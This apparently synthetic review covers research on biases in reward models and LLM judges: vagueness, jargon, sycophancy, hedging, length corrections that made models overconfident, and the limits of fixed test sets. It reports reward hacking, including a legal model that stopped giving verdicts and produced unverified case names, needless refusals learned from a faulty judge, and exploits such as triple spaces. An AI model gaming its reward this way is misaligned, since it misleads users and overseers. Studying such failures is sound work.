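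The last three answers differ, though people often call them all evasive. The hedged answer contains a date that a reader can check, while the vague one expresses no doubt and contains almost nothing that could turn out to be false. In recent studies, scorers mostly rewarded vagueness and penalised hedging, although some judges gave higher scores to hedged descriptions of images. Whether training leads to refusals depends on how the reward treats a missing answer.

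Hedges include phrases such as "I believe" and "perhaps", modal verbs such as "might", approximators such as "sort of", and impersonal phrases such as "it appears that" (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025, *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*).

### The five-feature matched-pair study

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested vagueness alongside length, list structure, jargon and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user), using 100 questions for each. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy. Most of the vagueness questions were about research on language processing, and people had written 78 of them.

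GPT-4o rewrote each answer twice to make the pairs, as described earlier for length. For vagueness, the first rewrite turned the answer into an overview that touched on many aspects without detail. The second made that overview concrete again by going deeper into the most relevant aspect, at about the same length.

The scorers were four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork data, and three LLM judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Crowd workers judged the pairs for every feature except vagueness, and had to justify each choice in writing. Three authors judged the vagueness pairs. They knew the subject, but they had also designed the study and could probably recognise the vague version.

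An invented set of ten pairs shows how to calculate skew and miscalibration.

| | Raters chose the vague version | Raters chose the specific version |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer chose the vague version | 1 | 5 |
| Scorer chose the specific version | 1 | 3 |

The scorer chose the vague version in six pairs, so its skew is 60%. The raters' skew is 20%. Scorer and raters disagreed in 5 + 1 = 6 pairs, so miscalibration is 60%, although the skews differ by only 40 points. A scorer that picked the vague version at random 60% of the time would disagree with these raters in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of pairs on average. The scorer in the example does slightly worse than chance.

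In the real study, the reward models' miscalibration averaged 39.4% over the five features and exceeded 50% for vagueness and jargon. The reward models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, while the raters chose it in 20.9%. By the calculation above, independent choices at those rates would disagree about 49% of the time, so the reward models' choices on jargon seem to have had almost no relation to the raters'. A rule that always picked the version with less jargon would have disagreed with the raters only 20.9% of the time.

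List structure had the lowest miscalibration, at 12.6%, because people usually preferred the structured version too. On sycophancy, the reward models chose the agreeable version no more often than people did, but they disagreed with people about when to choose it, and their miscalibration was 40.6%. The LLM judges chose the agreeable version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. In a separate test by Fein and colleagues, a user's wrong suggestion led five reward models to prefer the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of the cases they had ranked correctly without it.

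The five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe them as nearly three times as predictive of the model's choices, but that comparison leaves out the change of sign. People slightly disliked the features on average, so the reward model's preference for them was not just a stronger version of a human one.

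The training data partly explain the result for jargon, because Skywork's annotators had slightly favoured answers that used it. Jargon often accompanies expertise in ordinary text, but in a matched pair it adds only harder words. The researchers also suggest that people notice a feature more when little else differs.

The reward models' apparent preference for vague answers may partly be a preference for structured ones. In the printed example, the vague answer is a series of labelled points and the specific answer is prose. In the pairs designed to test structure, the models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time.

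### Retraining on counter-examples

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward model to prefer the chosen answer over the altered one, using 500 to 1,000 new pairs per feature. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

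| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Training the reward models to penalise these features clearly narrowed the gap with human raters only for vagueness and jargon. The gap grew slightly for sycophancy and structure. Those increases could be due to chance, but they make sense: the reward models had not been choosing sycophantic or structured versions more often than people did, so penalising those features would push the models away from the raters.

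A reward model could often pick the winner in the retraining pairs without learning anything about vagueness, because GPT-4o made the vague answer from one that had already lost. The fall in skew shows that the model did learn something about vagueness, and its accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Nobody optimised a writer model against these reward models before or after the correction, so the study measures only their disagreement with human raters on fixed answers.

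### Hedged answers to factual questions

*Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026) presents a benchmark called PolyJudge-Uncertain, which has 320 short factual questions in each of English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). Each question has a correct and an incorrect answer, and each answer has a direct and a hedged version, which makes 5,120 items. The only judge was GPT-4o-mini, which received the correct answer for reference.

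When the judge marked one answer at a time, hedging made almost no difference. It accepted 99.84% of correct direct answers and 99.92% of correct hedged ones. The results were very different when it had to choose the more correct of two answers or call a tie.

| Answers compared (1,280 pairs each) | Direct answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
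| Both incorrect | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Direct but incorrect, hedged but correct | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

The judge therefore used directness to break ties between correct answers but almost never let it outweigh correctness. If ties count as half a win, directness is worth about 6.5 points for correct answers and 0.13 points for incorrect ones under the Bradley–Terry formula, while lists were worth 0.64 points in the Skywork data. A reward model trained on such verdicts would have no reference answer to show which direct answers are correct, so it might learn to reward directness in incorrect answers too.

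It is debatable whether the judge made a mistake when both answers were correct. The instructions allowed a tie, which was the right verdict on correctness, but someone who knows both answers are right may reasonably prefer the one without "I think". Datta and Baitalik interpret the result as a preference, specific to this kind of task, for answers in the same format as the reference.

Their pilot study also shows how easily a test of hedging can go wrong. On its 80 items, based on five questions, the judge accepted 95% of correct direct answers but only 60% of correct hedged ones. Some of the hedged Hindi sentences turned out to be unnatural or ambiguous. After the researchers rewrote the templates and enlarged the benchmark, the judge no longer penalised hedging when it scored answers singly. Tests on an earlier benchmark, EMBER, had found a penalty in both single scoring and comparisons,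 so the lack of one here may not extend to other judges or harder questions.

Without a reference answer, directness can outweigh correctness. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on questions about mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. They compared answers that began "The answer is" with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good scorer should rank the answers in this order:

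correct and direct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and direct.

All five reward models preferred wrong answers that expressed no doubt to wrong answers that were hedged. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. The experiment compared the models' choices with an answer key rather than with readers' judgements, so it shows only that they departed from correctness.

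Fein and colleagues' length correction, which removes one direction from the reward model's activations, also reduced this bias. Afterwards, each model preferred the direct version on questions where it could identify the right answer, and the hedged version where it could not. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

A related correction, removing the directions for confidence from reward models, had mixed results. The researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and recorded which label scored highest. They then correlated that label with whether the reward model had identified the correct answer. The correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model. In another it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, presumably because the removed directions also contained useful information about how likely the answer was to be right.

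Hedging can also lower the score of a single answer when the question has no one right answer. Kharchenko and colleagues had seven language models mark answers to job-interview questions out of five. Confident answers averaged 3.276, and hedged answers with the same content averaged 2.610, about 20% lower. The paper gives 25.6%, apparently because it divides the difference by the lower score. When the models explained their hiring decisions, they cited missing detail in 60 of 66 interviews with hedged answers and 53 of 66 with confident ones, although the content was the same. The study has no human ratings, so it can't show that the models differ from human interviewers, who might also mark down hedging. Even so, the penalty could be unfair to women, who hedged slightly more than men in interviews, according to research the paper cites.

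### Wording typical of a particular model

Confident phrasing is one of many habits that make a language model's prose recognisable. Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models respond to such habits in general. For each of ten language models, they calculated how probable the model found a given answer, measured as the average log-probability per byte of text. They then subtracted the median for the other nine models:

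Δs = s(this model) − median s(the other nine models).

A high Δs means the answer is more typical of this model than of the others. Subtracting the median corrects for simple, common sentences, which are probable under every model. The researchers correlated Δs with each reward model's scores for 4,800 answers that 24 language models wrote to users' requests.

The correlations between an answer's resemblance to a language model and its ranking by a reward model averaged only about 0.1 in size, but for particular language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, some positive and some negative. Squaring those figures suggests that resemblance to one model can account for 4% to 16% of the variation in ranking. Some of this may be legitimate, because an answer typical of a good model may well be good, and the researchers acknowledge that style and content are hard to separate here. But a writer model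 trained against such a reward model could score higher by imitating the favoured style, though they did not test this.

### How people rate confident wording

None of these experiments on hedging had people judge the same pairs as the scorers. The best evidence about human raters comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024), in which five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to be cautious and uncertain, or authoritative and persuasive. Separate groups of crowd workers rated the texts' quality, assertiveness and errors, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

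| Instruction to the model | Crowd's quality rating (1–5) | Factual error rate, crowd minus authors (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 2.95 | −5.3 |
| None | 3.75 | −16.2 |
| Be assertive | 3.84 | −22.3 |

Crowd workers missed factual errors in assertive, cautious and ordinary texts, but missed the most in assertive ones. They also thought that cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the authors found fewer. A reward model trained on crowd workers' choices may therefore learn to treat confidence as a sign of accuracy.

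Asking for assertive text raised the quality rating by only 0.09, whereas asking for caution lowered it by 0.80. Hedging may not explain all of that drop, because the cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and refusal lowered quality ratings more than any other type of error. After a disclaimer about limited knowledge of making sloe gin, one cautious answer described ordinary gin instead, so the advice was worse as well as less confident.

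Across all the texts, the correlation between assertiveness and quality was 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that people may rate texts higher because they sound assertive, or may find good texts more assertive. They also found that Llama 2, trained by reinforcement learning on human feedback, was more assertive at a given quality than Command, which was fine-tuned on preference scores without reinforcement learning. The models also differed in size and training data, so this is only weak evidence that optimisation increases assertiveness.

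Raters can also agree that an answer is cautious but disagree about whether that is good. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 LLM judges compared about 50,000 pairs of answers, overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. Even when two judges preferred different answers overall, they agreed 85.9% of the time about which answer had more of an attribute. Seven people also compared 21 pairs selected because LLM judges disagreed about them. They agreed on 92.8% of attribute comparisons but only 57.6% of overall choices.

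The human sample is tiny, and the judges agreed much less on factual accuracy (64.2%) than on most other attributes. But the results suggest that many disagreements come from how much weight a judge gives each attribute. When Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons fixed and fitted new weights to reference labels, average agreement with the labels on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. A developer who thinks a judge penalises hedging too much could perhaps refit the judge's weights this way, given labels from readers they trust.

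### Descriptions of images

*Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2026) found a preference for hedging instead. The researchers made 96 answers to questions about pictures less direct, for example by changing "there is" to "there appears to be". Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 all scored the edited answers higher, by 0.17 to 0.20 points on average. Each model also marked one to three fewer answers as hallucinated, meaning that the answer described something absent from the picture.

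Besides adding hedges, the edits put "Based on the visual information in the image" at the beginning and an empty sentence of praise for the picture at the end. The experiment therefore shows that judges can reward extra wording that adds no facts, but it can't isolate the effect of hedging.

The judge's task may explain the contrast with the factual questions. If a picture contains no dog, a judge looking for false claims may be more lenient towards "there appears to be a dog" than towards "there is a dog". If the judge is choosing the better answer and can confirm the fact, the hedge only makes the answer weaker. This explanation fits the experiments, but none of them varied the judge's task while keeping the texts fixed.

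Liang and colleagues also studied hedging in a set of preference pairs labelled by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model. Preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as rejected ones, even when the two differed in length by no more than 15%. They then trained a writer model on GPT-4V's preferences with DPO, and it produced 2.3 times as many hedges as before. On one benchmark, the share of answers with at least one hedge rose from 11% to 55%.

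Hedging increased under optimisation for a learned preference, but it was measured only twice, before and after. The hedge totals don't adjust for the length of the trained model's answers, so longer answers may account for some of the increase. The hedged answers in the preference pairs may also have been better for other reasons, such as containing fewer mistakes. The study has no human ratings of the trained model's hedging, so it doesn't show whether readers found the new answers more honest or just more irritating.

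A writer model can also avoid false claims by making fewer claims. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes training a model to write detailed image captions, with Gemini 3 Pro giving each caption a single overall score. The reward rose quickly while the captions got shorter, with fewer hallucinations but more omissions. Gemini 3 Pro also measured these errors, using human-written captions of 160 images for comparison.

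The method proposed in the paper scores individual differences between a caption and a reference caption, and treats hedging as an error if the image is clear. It then multiplies the reward by

exp(−c × max(0, number of ambiguous phrases − free allowance)).

As an illustration, if c were 0.1 and the allowance were three hedging phrases (such as "possibly" or "might be"), a caption with eight would receive exp(−0.1 × 5), or about 61%, of its reward. The allowance increases with caption length, so occasional hedging isn't penalised. Above the allowance, the penalty applies whether or not the doubt is justified.

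### Legal answers without a verdict

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, provide a striking example of a model that stops giving answers. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that they wrote by hand. Leaving out the baseline adjustments, it was

1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length.

The researchers measured each feature in standard deviations from the original model's average and capped the value at three in either direction. The reward did not depend on whether the answer was correct, or even present. The experiment therefore shows the effect of rewarding legal style directly, but it can't show that a reward model trained on lawyers' preferences would make the same mistake.

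For each question, the writer model produced eight responses, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. The reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 over 476 training steps. The table shows results on 320 questions kept out of training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with a properly formatted answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
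| Accuracy among those responses | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

Accuracy fell by 0.43 to 0.072, and missing answers account for the entire drop. Only 10.9% of responses contained an answer, and 65.7% of those answers were correct (0.109 × 0.657 = 0.072). The apparent improvement in accuracy among answered questions is based on only about 35 responses. In a smaller test on 84 questions, accuracy among answered questions fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, but only five responses contained an answer after training.

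Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention, but the model may have run out of space. They asked for the verdict at the end of the response and limited responses to 256 tokens. Responses averaged 250 tokens over the second half of training, and the reward kept increasing up to about 308 words, which is longer than the limit allowed, so a verdict at the end would often have been cut off. The researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish truncation from a learned reluctance to answer, and say that testing the trained model with a higher limit would show which it was.

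They also offer a proof that not answering is the best strategy under such a reward. It assumes that a response can contain the same citations, legal terms and number of words with or without a verdict. Under that assumption, though, adding a verdict doesn't change the reward. Not answering is strictly better only if responses with verdicts tend to be shorter, or if the verdict takes up space that could be used to earn points. Their suggested remedies include putting the verdict first, rewarding correctness, and capping the reward for length below the token limit.

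The citations show the same emphasis on appearance. The researchers' software extracted 12 case names from the trained model's responses to the 84 questions. All passed a format check, which required only that each party's name have at least three letters. One of them, "Boxx v. Long", appeared five times. Some of the names may be shortened forms of real cases, so the researchers recommend checking them against a legal database before calling any invented.

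### Rewards that encourage guessing or refusal

A reward for correctness alone can push a model in the opposite direction, towards guessing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) explains that such rewards treat a wrong answer and an abstention alike. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. If a wrong answer scores −1 instead, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so guessing beats abstaining only when p is above 50%. The paper proposes having the model state its confidence and rewarding it for both correctness and calibration. A penalty on length can also produce overconfidence, though less directly, as the next section shows.

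When an LLM judge supplies the reward, the expected reward for an answer depends on how likely the judge is to accept it. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained a model with a judge that wrongly rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states. With the invented penalty above, an answer with a 1 in 12 chance of acceptance would score −0.83 on average, so refusing would score higher even for a model that knew every capital.

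The trained model refused to answer 98% of new questions of this kind. To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance changed only those 12 verdicts by hand under another grader, and the refusal rate rose from 5% to 90%. The model could still name the capitals, answering 94% of the questions correctly when the researchers blocked "I don't know". Its overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the problem.

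## A length penalty that made answers overconfident

Developers usually correct a reward model for one feature at a time and test the correction on answers that already exist. Lamparth and colleagues went further and trained a writer model against a score corrected for length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate. The researchers call this kind of failure reward bias substitution, in which a correction reduces the reward for one feature and optimisation then changes another feature of the text.

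### The experiment

The writer model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, and the reward model was an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork family. For each prompt, the writer model produced four answers of up to 256 tokens, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. A KL penalty kept the model near its starting point. The researchers also subtracted a charge for length:

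score = reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100.

They trained for 600 steps with λ at 0, 4 or 8, using four random seeds for each value, for twelve runs in total. A 200-token answer loses nothing when λ is 0, 8 points when λ is 4 and 16 points when λ is 8. Since training compares answers to the same prompt, only differences in penalty matter. At λ = 8, a 200-token answer loses 4 points more than a 150-token one. On the Bradley–Terry scale, it can only make up that difference if the reward model predicts that 98% of people would prefer it to the shorter answer. At λ = 4, the difference is 2 points and the share is 88%.

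After training, each model answered 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and stated how likely each answer was to be right. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers against a key. The models also answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
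| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Calibration error (points) | 26 | 25 | 30 | 41 |
| Confidence as a guide to correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Calibration error is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy across ten confidence bands. The last row gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that stated confidence does not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

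Training without the length penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the deterioration, not reinforcement learning in general. The steady MMLU results suggest that the model hadn't suffered a broad loss of knowledge. The penalty also had no clear effect on sycophancy. When a user questioned a correct answer, the models abandoned it 58%, 65% and 60% of the time as λ increased, compared with 65% before training.

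As the length penalty rose from λ = 0 to λ = 8, the gap between the model's average confidence and its accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points. Calling the answers "overconfident" is accurate but slightly misleading, because accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by only 4.

The size of the drop in accuracy is also uncertain. The 95% interval at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. With 1,000 questions, sampling error alone would be about ±3 points, so most of the uncertainty must come from differences between the four training runs. At λ = 4, the changes in confidence and accuracy could be due to chance.

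The weaker penalty had already brought the average length back to about where it started. Clear harm appeared only under a penalty that shortened answers to well below their original length. The researchers also used fixed values of λ instead of estimating how much the reward model relied on length. The experiment may therefore be better evidence about the effects of demanding brevity than about the effects of removing a preference for long answers.

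### Whether confidence explains the errors

Lamparth and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the shift towards confidence. Language models often write more when they are uncertain, because they add qualifications, so a length penalty discourages hedging. The reward model also gives confident answers higher scores, as Fein and colleagues found.

Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence in the new answers than in the old ones. They also didn't count refusals, which would lower accuracy without the model getting any facts wrong, though they think refusals are unlikely to have increased. They measured confidence as a stated probability, and the model may have treated that number differently from phrases such as "I think". Confidence and errors both increased under the penalty, but it isn't clear whether one caused the other.

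Other experiments suggest that the side effect is hard to predict. In one experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, researchers applied the same kind of length penalty to three other writer models, using a different reward model. GPT-4's preference for the answers still declined late in training, and the models became over-cautious and refused too much, almost the opposite of overconfidence. The researchers gave examples of the refusals but didn't compare how often models refused with and without the penalty.

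A separate audit of the same Skywork reward model found other features to exploit. It tested 17 candidates by rewriting answers without changing their length. Ten of them, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official, raised the reward model's score but made the answers worse according to an LLM judge.

The main experiment used one small writer model, one reward model and one set of prompts. It measured quality by factual accuracy on short questions, and no readers rated the ordinary answers the model was trained to write. Readers might have preferred the shorter answers to everyday requests, or disliked them for reasons unrelated to confidence. The results therefore show a corrected score diverging from factual accuracy, which is only part of what readers value.

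### From a fixed test set to optimised text

The paper's general argument doesn't depend on this experiment. It starts with a fixed test set, which the researchers use to estimate how much the score depends on each feature.

Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of an answer's length, confidence and true quality, each measured in standard deviations, while readers care only about quality. A regression on the test set, which estimates how much the score rises with each feature when the others stay the same, gives each a weight of 1. The correction subtracts length from the score. Repeating the regression on the same texts gives length a weight of 0 and leaves the other two at 1, so the correction appears to have worked perfectly.

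Training then changes the texts, and the result depends on how the features are related in the writer model's own answers. Suppose they are normally distributed, and confidence is unrelated to quality. Training against the score raises average confidence by

(weight on confidence + r × weight on length) / β,

where r is the correlation between length and confidence in the original answers and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Let β be 1 and r be −0.5, so that longer answers tend to be less confident. Before the correction, training raises confidence by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 standard deviations. After the correction, the weight on length is 0 and confidence rises by 1.

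The reward per unit of confidence is the same as before, but confidence rises further because the old reward for length had limited it. If the correction is strong enough to make the weight on length −1, confidence rises by 1.5.

Answers can also get shorter when the score gives length no weight. If length is unrelated to quality in this example, training against the corrected score shortens answers by 0.5 standard deviations, because confident answers tend to be short. The low average length at λ = 8 is therefore consistent with too strong a penalty but doesn't prove it.

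### Possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two writer models, one trained against the original score and one against the corrected score. They check whether true quality differs between the two models, and whether any unwanted feature differs other than the one the correction targeted.

| | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
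|---|---|---|
| Quality rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Quality stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Quality falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

When a correction improves quality, the gain can hide a new problem that the correction caused. Overcorrection may occur because the correction is too large, in which case a smaller one would help, or because the feature being corrected carries useful information, as length does when a longer answer covers more. In the second case, even a partial correction can lower quality. To find out which cause applies, researchers can apply a quarter, half and three quarters of the correction and check whether quality ever rises above its uncorrected level.

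Whether the correction helps can also depend on the test set used to estimate it. In one simulation, the score depended on both the targeted feature and its square. Lowering the feature's average in the test set by 1.5 standard deviations changed the feature's estimated weight from 1.0 to −1.4. The correction caused harmful substitution with the first estimate but improved quality with the second.

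By this classification, the main experiment is a case of harmful substitution at λ = 8, since accuracy fell and confidence rose. But the label applies whether or not the new feature caused the loss of quality. The results fit "overcorrection with a side effect" about as well, meaning that the penalty damaged accuracy directly and the four-point rise in confidence was incidental.

### Why scores on the fixed set can't tell them apart

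The central theorem is that no statistic calculated on the fixed test set can reliably distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection. This applies to accuracy, win rates and every correlation between the score and a feature.

The proof changes only the writer model and keeps the test set, the reward model and the correction the same. In the example above, removing length from the score changes average confidence by −r and average quality by −q, where q is the correlation between length and quality in the writer model's answers. The table adapts the proof's four cases, with β = 1.

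| Writer model | Length and confidence (r) | Length and quality (q) | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| C | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same test set, so any statistic calculated from it is the same in every row. Adding texts or features to the test set doesn't help, because the missing information is about the writer model.

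In the original proof, r is +0.5 for writer models B and C, so confidence falls after the correction. The paper still counts this as substitution because its definition includes any change in another unwanted feature, even a decrease. The theorem holds with either sign, but "substitution" is a strange name for a case where the writer model relies less on both features.

The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common. It also assumes that the test set doesn't come from the writer model. If it does, and β is known, researchers can estimate the outcome by giving more weight to texts that the optimised model would favour. This estimate becomes unreliable under strong optimisation, because the model then mostly writes texts that were rare in the test set.

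Some practical evidence points to the same problem. In an earlier comparison of four reward models, the one with the highest RewardBench score (79.8) produced the weakest writer model, while one that scored 73.6 produced the strongest. But these were single training runs, and the writer models' average results differed by only 1.2 points. In another study, retraining a reward model changed its test accuracy by at most one point, yet human raters found the resulting writer model significantly more useful, by 57.8% to 50.9%. That was also a single run, but it shows that a fixed test can miss an improvement that people notice.

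### A test that can tell them apart

A second theorem shows that researchers can identify the outcome if they measure true quality and every unwanted feature in text from both optimised writer models. The proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes. In practice, the hard parts are measuring true quality and knowing which features to track.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising with best-of-n or a short run of reinforcement learning, using at least two writer models of different origins. They also recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. A clean result would rule out substitution only among the measured features, so a model could still have learned an unmeasured habit such as adding triple spaces.

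Sycophancy is on the list partly because it is related to length. The researchers analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. They found that responses endorsing the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post. A reward for brevity could therefore favour sycophancy. However, length wasn't reliably related to the models' separate yes-or-no verdicts on the same posts, and the length penalty in the main experiment didn't make the writer model clearly more sycophantic.

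The paper also recommends reporting the spread of scores before and after a correction, because a wider spread has the same effect as a weaker KL penalty. Subtracting a feature can widen the spread if that feature had been cancelling out others. In one example, the typical size of the scores rises from 1.12 to 1.41, which is equivalent to reducing β by about a fifth.

### Two published corrections tested again

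Lamparth and colleagues applied two existing length corrections to five reward models. The first, the local regression described earlier, subtracts the usual score for an answer's length. The second, from Fein and colleagues, removes a direction for wordiness from the reward model's activations. Lamparth and colleagues used a small Llama model to write 64 answers to each prompt, then selected the one each reward model scored highest before and after correction.

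The local regression pools answers to many different questions, so a difference between questions can look like a length bias. Suppose answers to one question are about 100 words long and score 1, while answers to a harder question are about 500 words long and score 3. Suppose also that length doesn't affect the score among answers to the same question. Across the whole set, the score still rises by 0.005 points per word. Subtracting that amount removes the overall trend, but a 520-word answer to the harder question now scores 0.2 points less than an equally good 480-word answer. Best-of-n compares only answers to the same question, so the correction biases it towards shorter answers, although the original scores had no length bias within either question.

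The results were similar for the real reward models. On AlpacaEval prompts, the local correction reduced the average strength of the overall correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average strength among answers to the same prompt rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The table gives the same-prompt correlation for each reward model and how often an LLM judge preferred the corrected model's choices to the original model's, after controlling for length.

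| Reward model | Original correlation | After local correction | After activation correction | Win rate, local | Win rate, activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen AI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
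| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The local correction made the choices significantly worse for two reward models and better for two others. The activation correction helped four and harmed one. Most of the differences were small. The largest loss on school maths problems was 3.6 percentage points of accuracy, from applying the local correction to the Allen AI model.

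The correlation with length among answers to the same prompt doesn't predict these results either. After the activation correction, the Allen AI model had almost no such correlation, but it had the lowest win rate in the table. The smallest Skywork model ended with the strongest preference for short answers and still improved. These results support the broader claim that a correction's effect is hard to predict without testing the optimised text. They also mean that fixing the correlation within each prompt wouldn't be enough.

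The comparison may be slightly unfair to the local correction. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, and they tested the local correction at a single setting without tuning its strength for each reward model. They also didn't measure features other than length in the selected answers, so the failures could be overcorrection or substitution.

### Thirty published corrections

The researchers then reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward models or related training methods. None had reported enough to establish a full success. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes only from the new tests above. Another twelve reported better results from optimised writer models but didn't measure enough other features to rule out a side effect. The remaining thirteen didn't measure or isolate the correction's effect on the quality of optimised text.

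This finding is mostly about missing measurements. A correction that raised quality may have had no side effects, and one bad setting doesn't make a method useless. For example, the activation correction is among the five failures even though it improved the choices of four out of five reward models.

Some of the classifications are also open to dispute. In one setting, a method that adds a length penalty to DPO lowered how often GPT-4 preferred the model's Reddit summaries to the dataset's, from about 56% to 45%. Lamparth and colleagues estimate that this drop is statistically significant, but the method's developers had said it was not. Each setting was a single training run, so neither assessment accounts for variation between runs.

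One correction used a small separate model to absorb the effect of length. It produced shorter answers, and people preferred them to the uncorrected model's answers 57% of the time, with ties counted as half. Its developers reported no margin of error and didn't check whether the answers had become more confident. None of the 30 works measured confidence in optimised text.

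## Language-model judges used to train writers

The reward models in the last two sections output a number without explanation. An LLM judge can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which usually makes it more accurate on fixed test sets. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether reasoning also makes a judge better at training a writer model. One found that it does, and the other that it usually doesn't. Both measured quality with a gold scorer, which gave high marks to worthless text in the first experiment.

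### Judges trained to imitate a larger model

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) chose gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as their gold scorer. It reasoned at length about each answer before giving it a whole-number score from 0 to 9. The researchers collected about 164,000 of these scores, on answers to a wide range of requests, and trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce them.

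Some of these judges were direct judges, which give a score at once. The others were reasoning judges, which first learned to copy the gold scorer's written reasoning as well as its scores. They then practised by reinforcement learning, with a reward of

1 − (judge's score − gold score)² / 81.

A score two points off earned 0.95, and one nine points off earned nothing. This training mainly improved the judges' formatting. The share of malformed replies, such as those that never stopped, fell from between 5% and 10% to less than 1%.

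The researchers measured agreement with the gold scorer using Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Fine-tuning raised the agreement of the 14-billion-parameter direct judge from 41.7 to 87.8. The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters reached 85.9 and 89.3, so the two kinds of judge agreed with the gold scorer about equally well on fixed texts.

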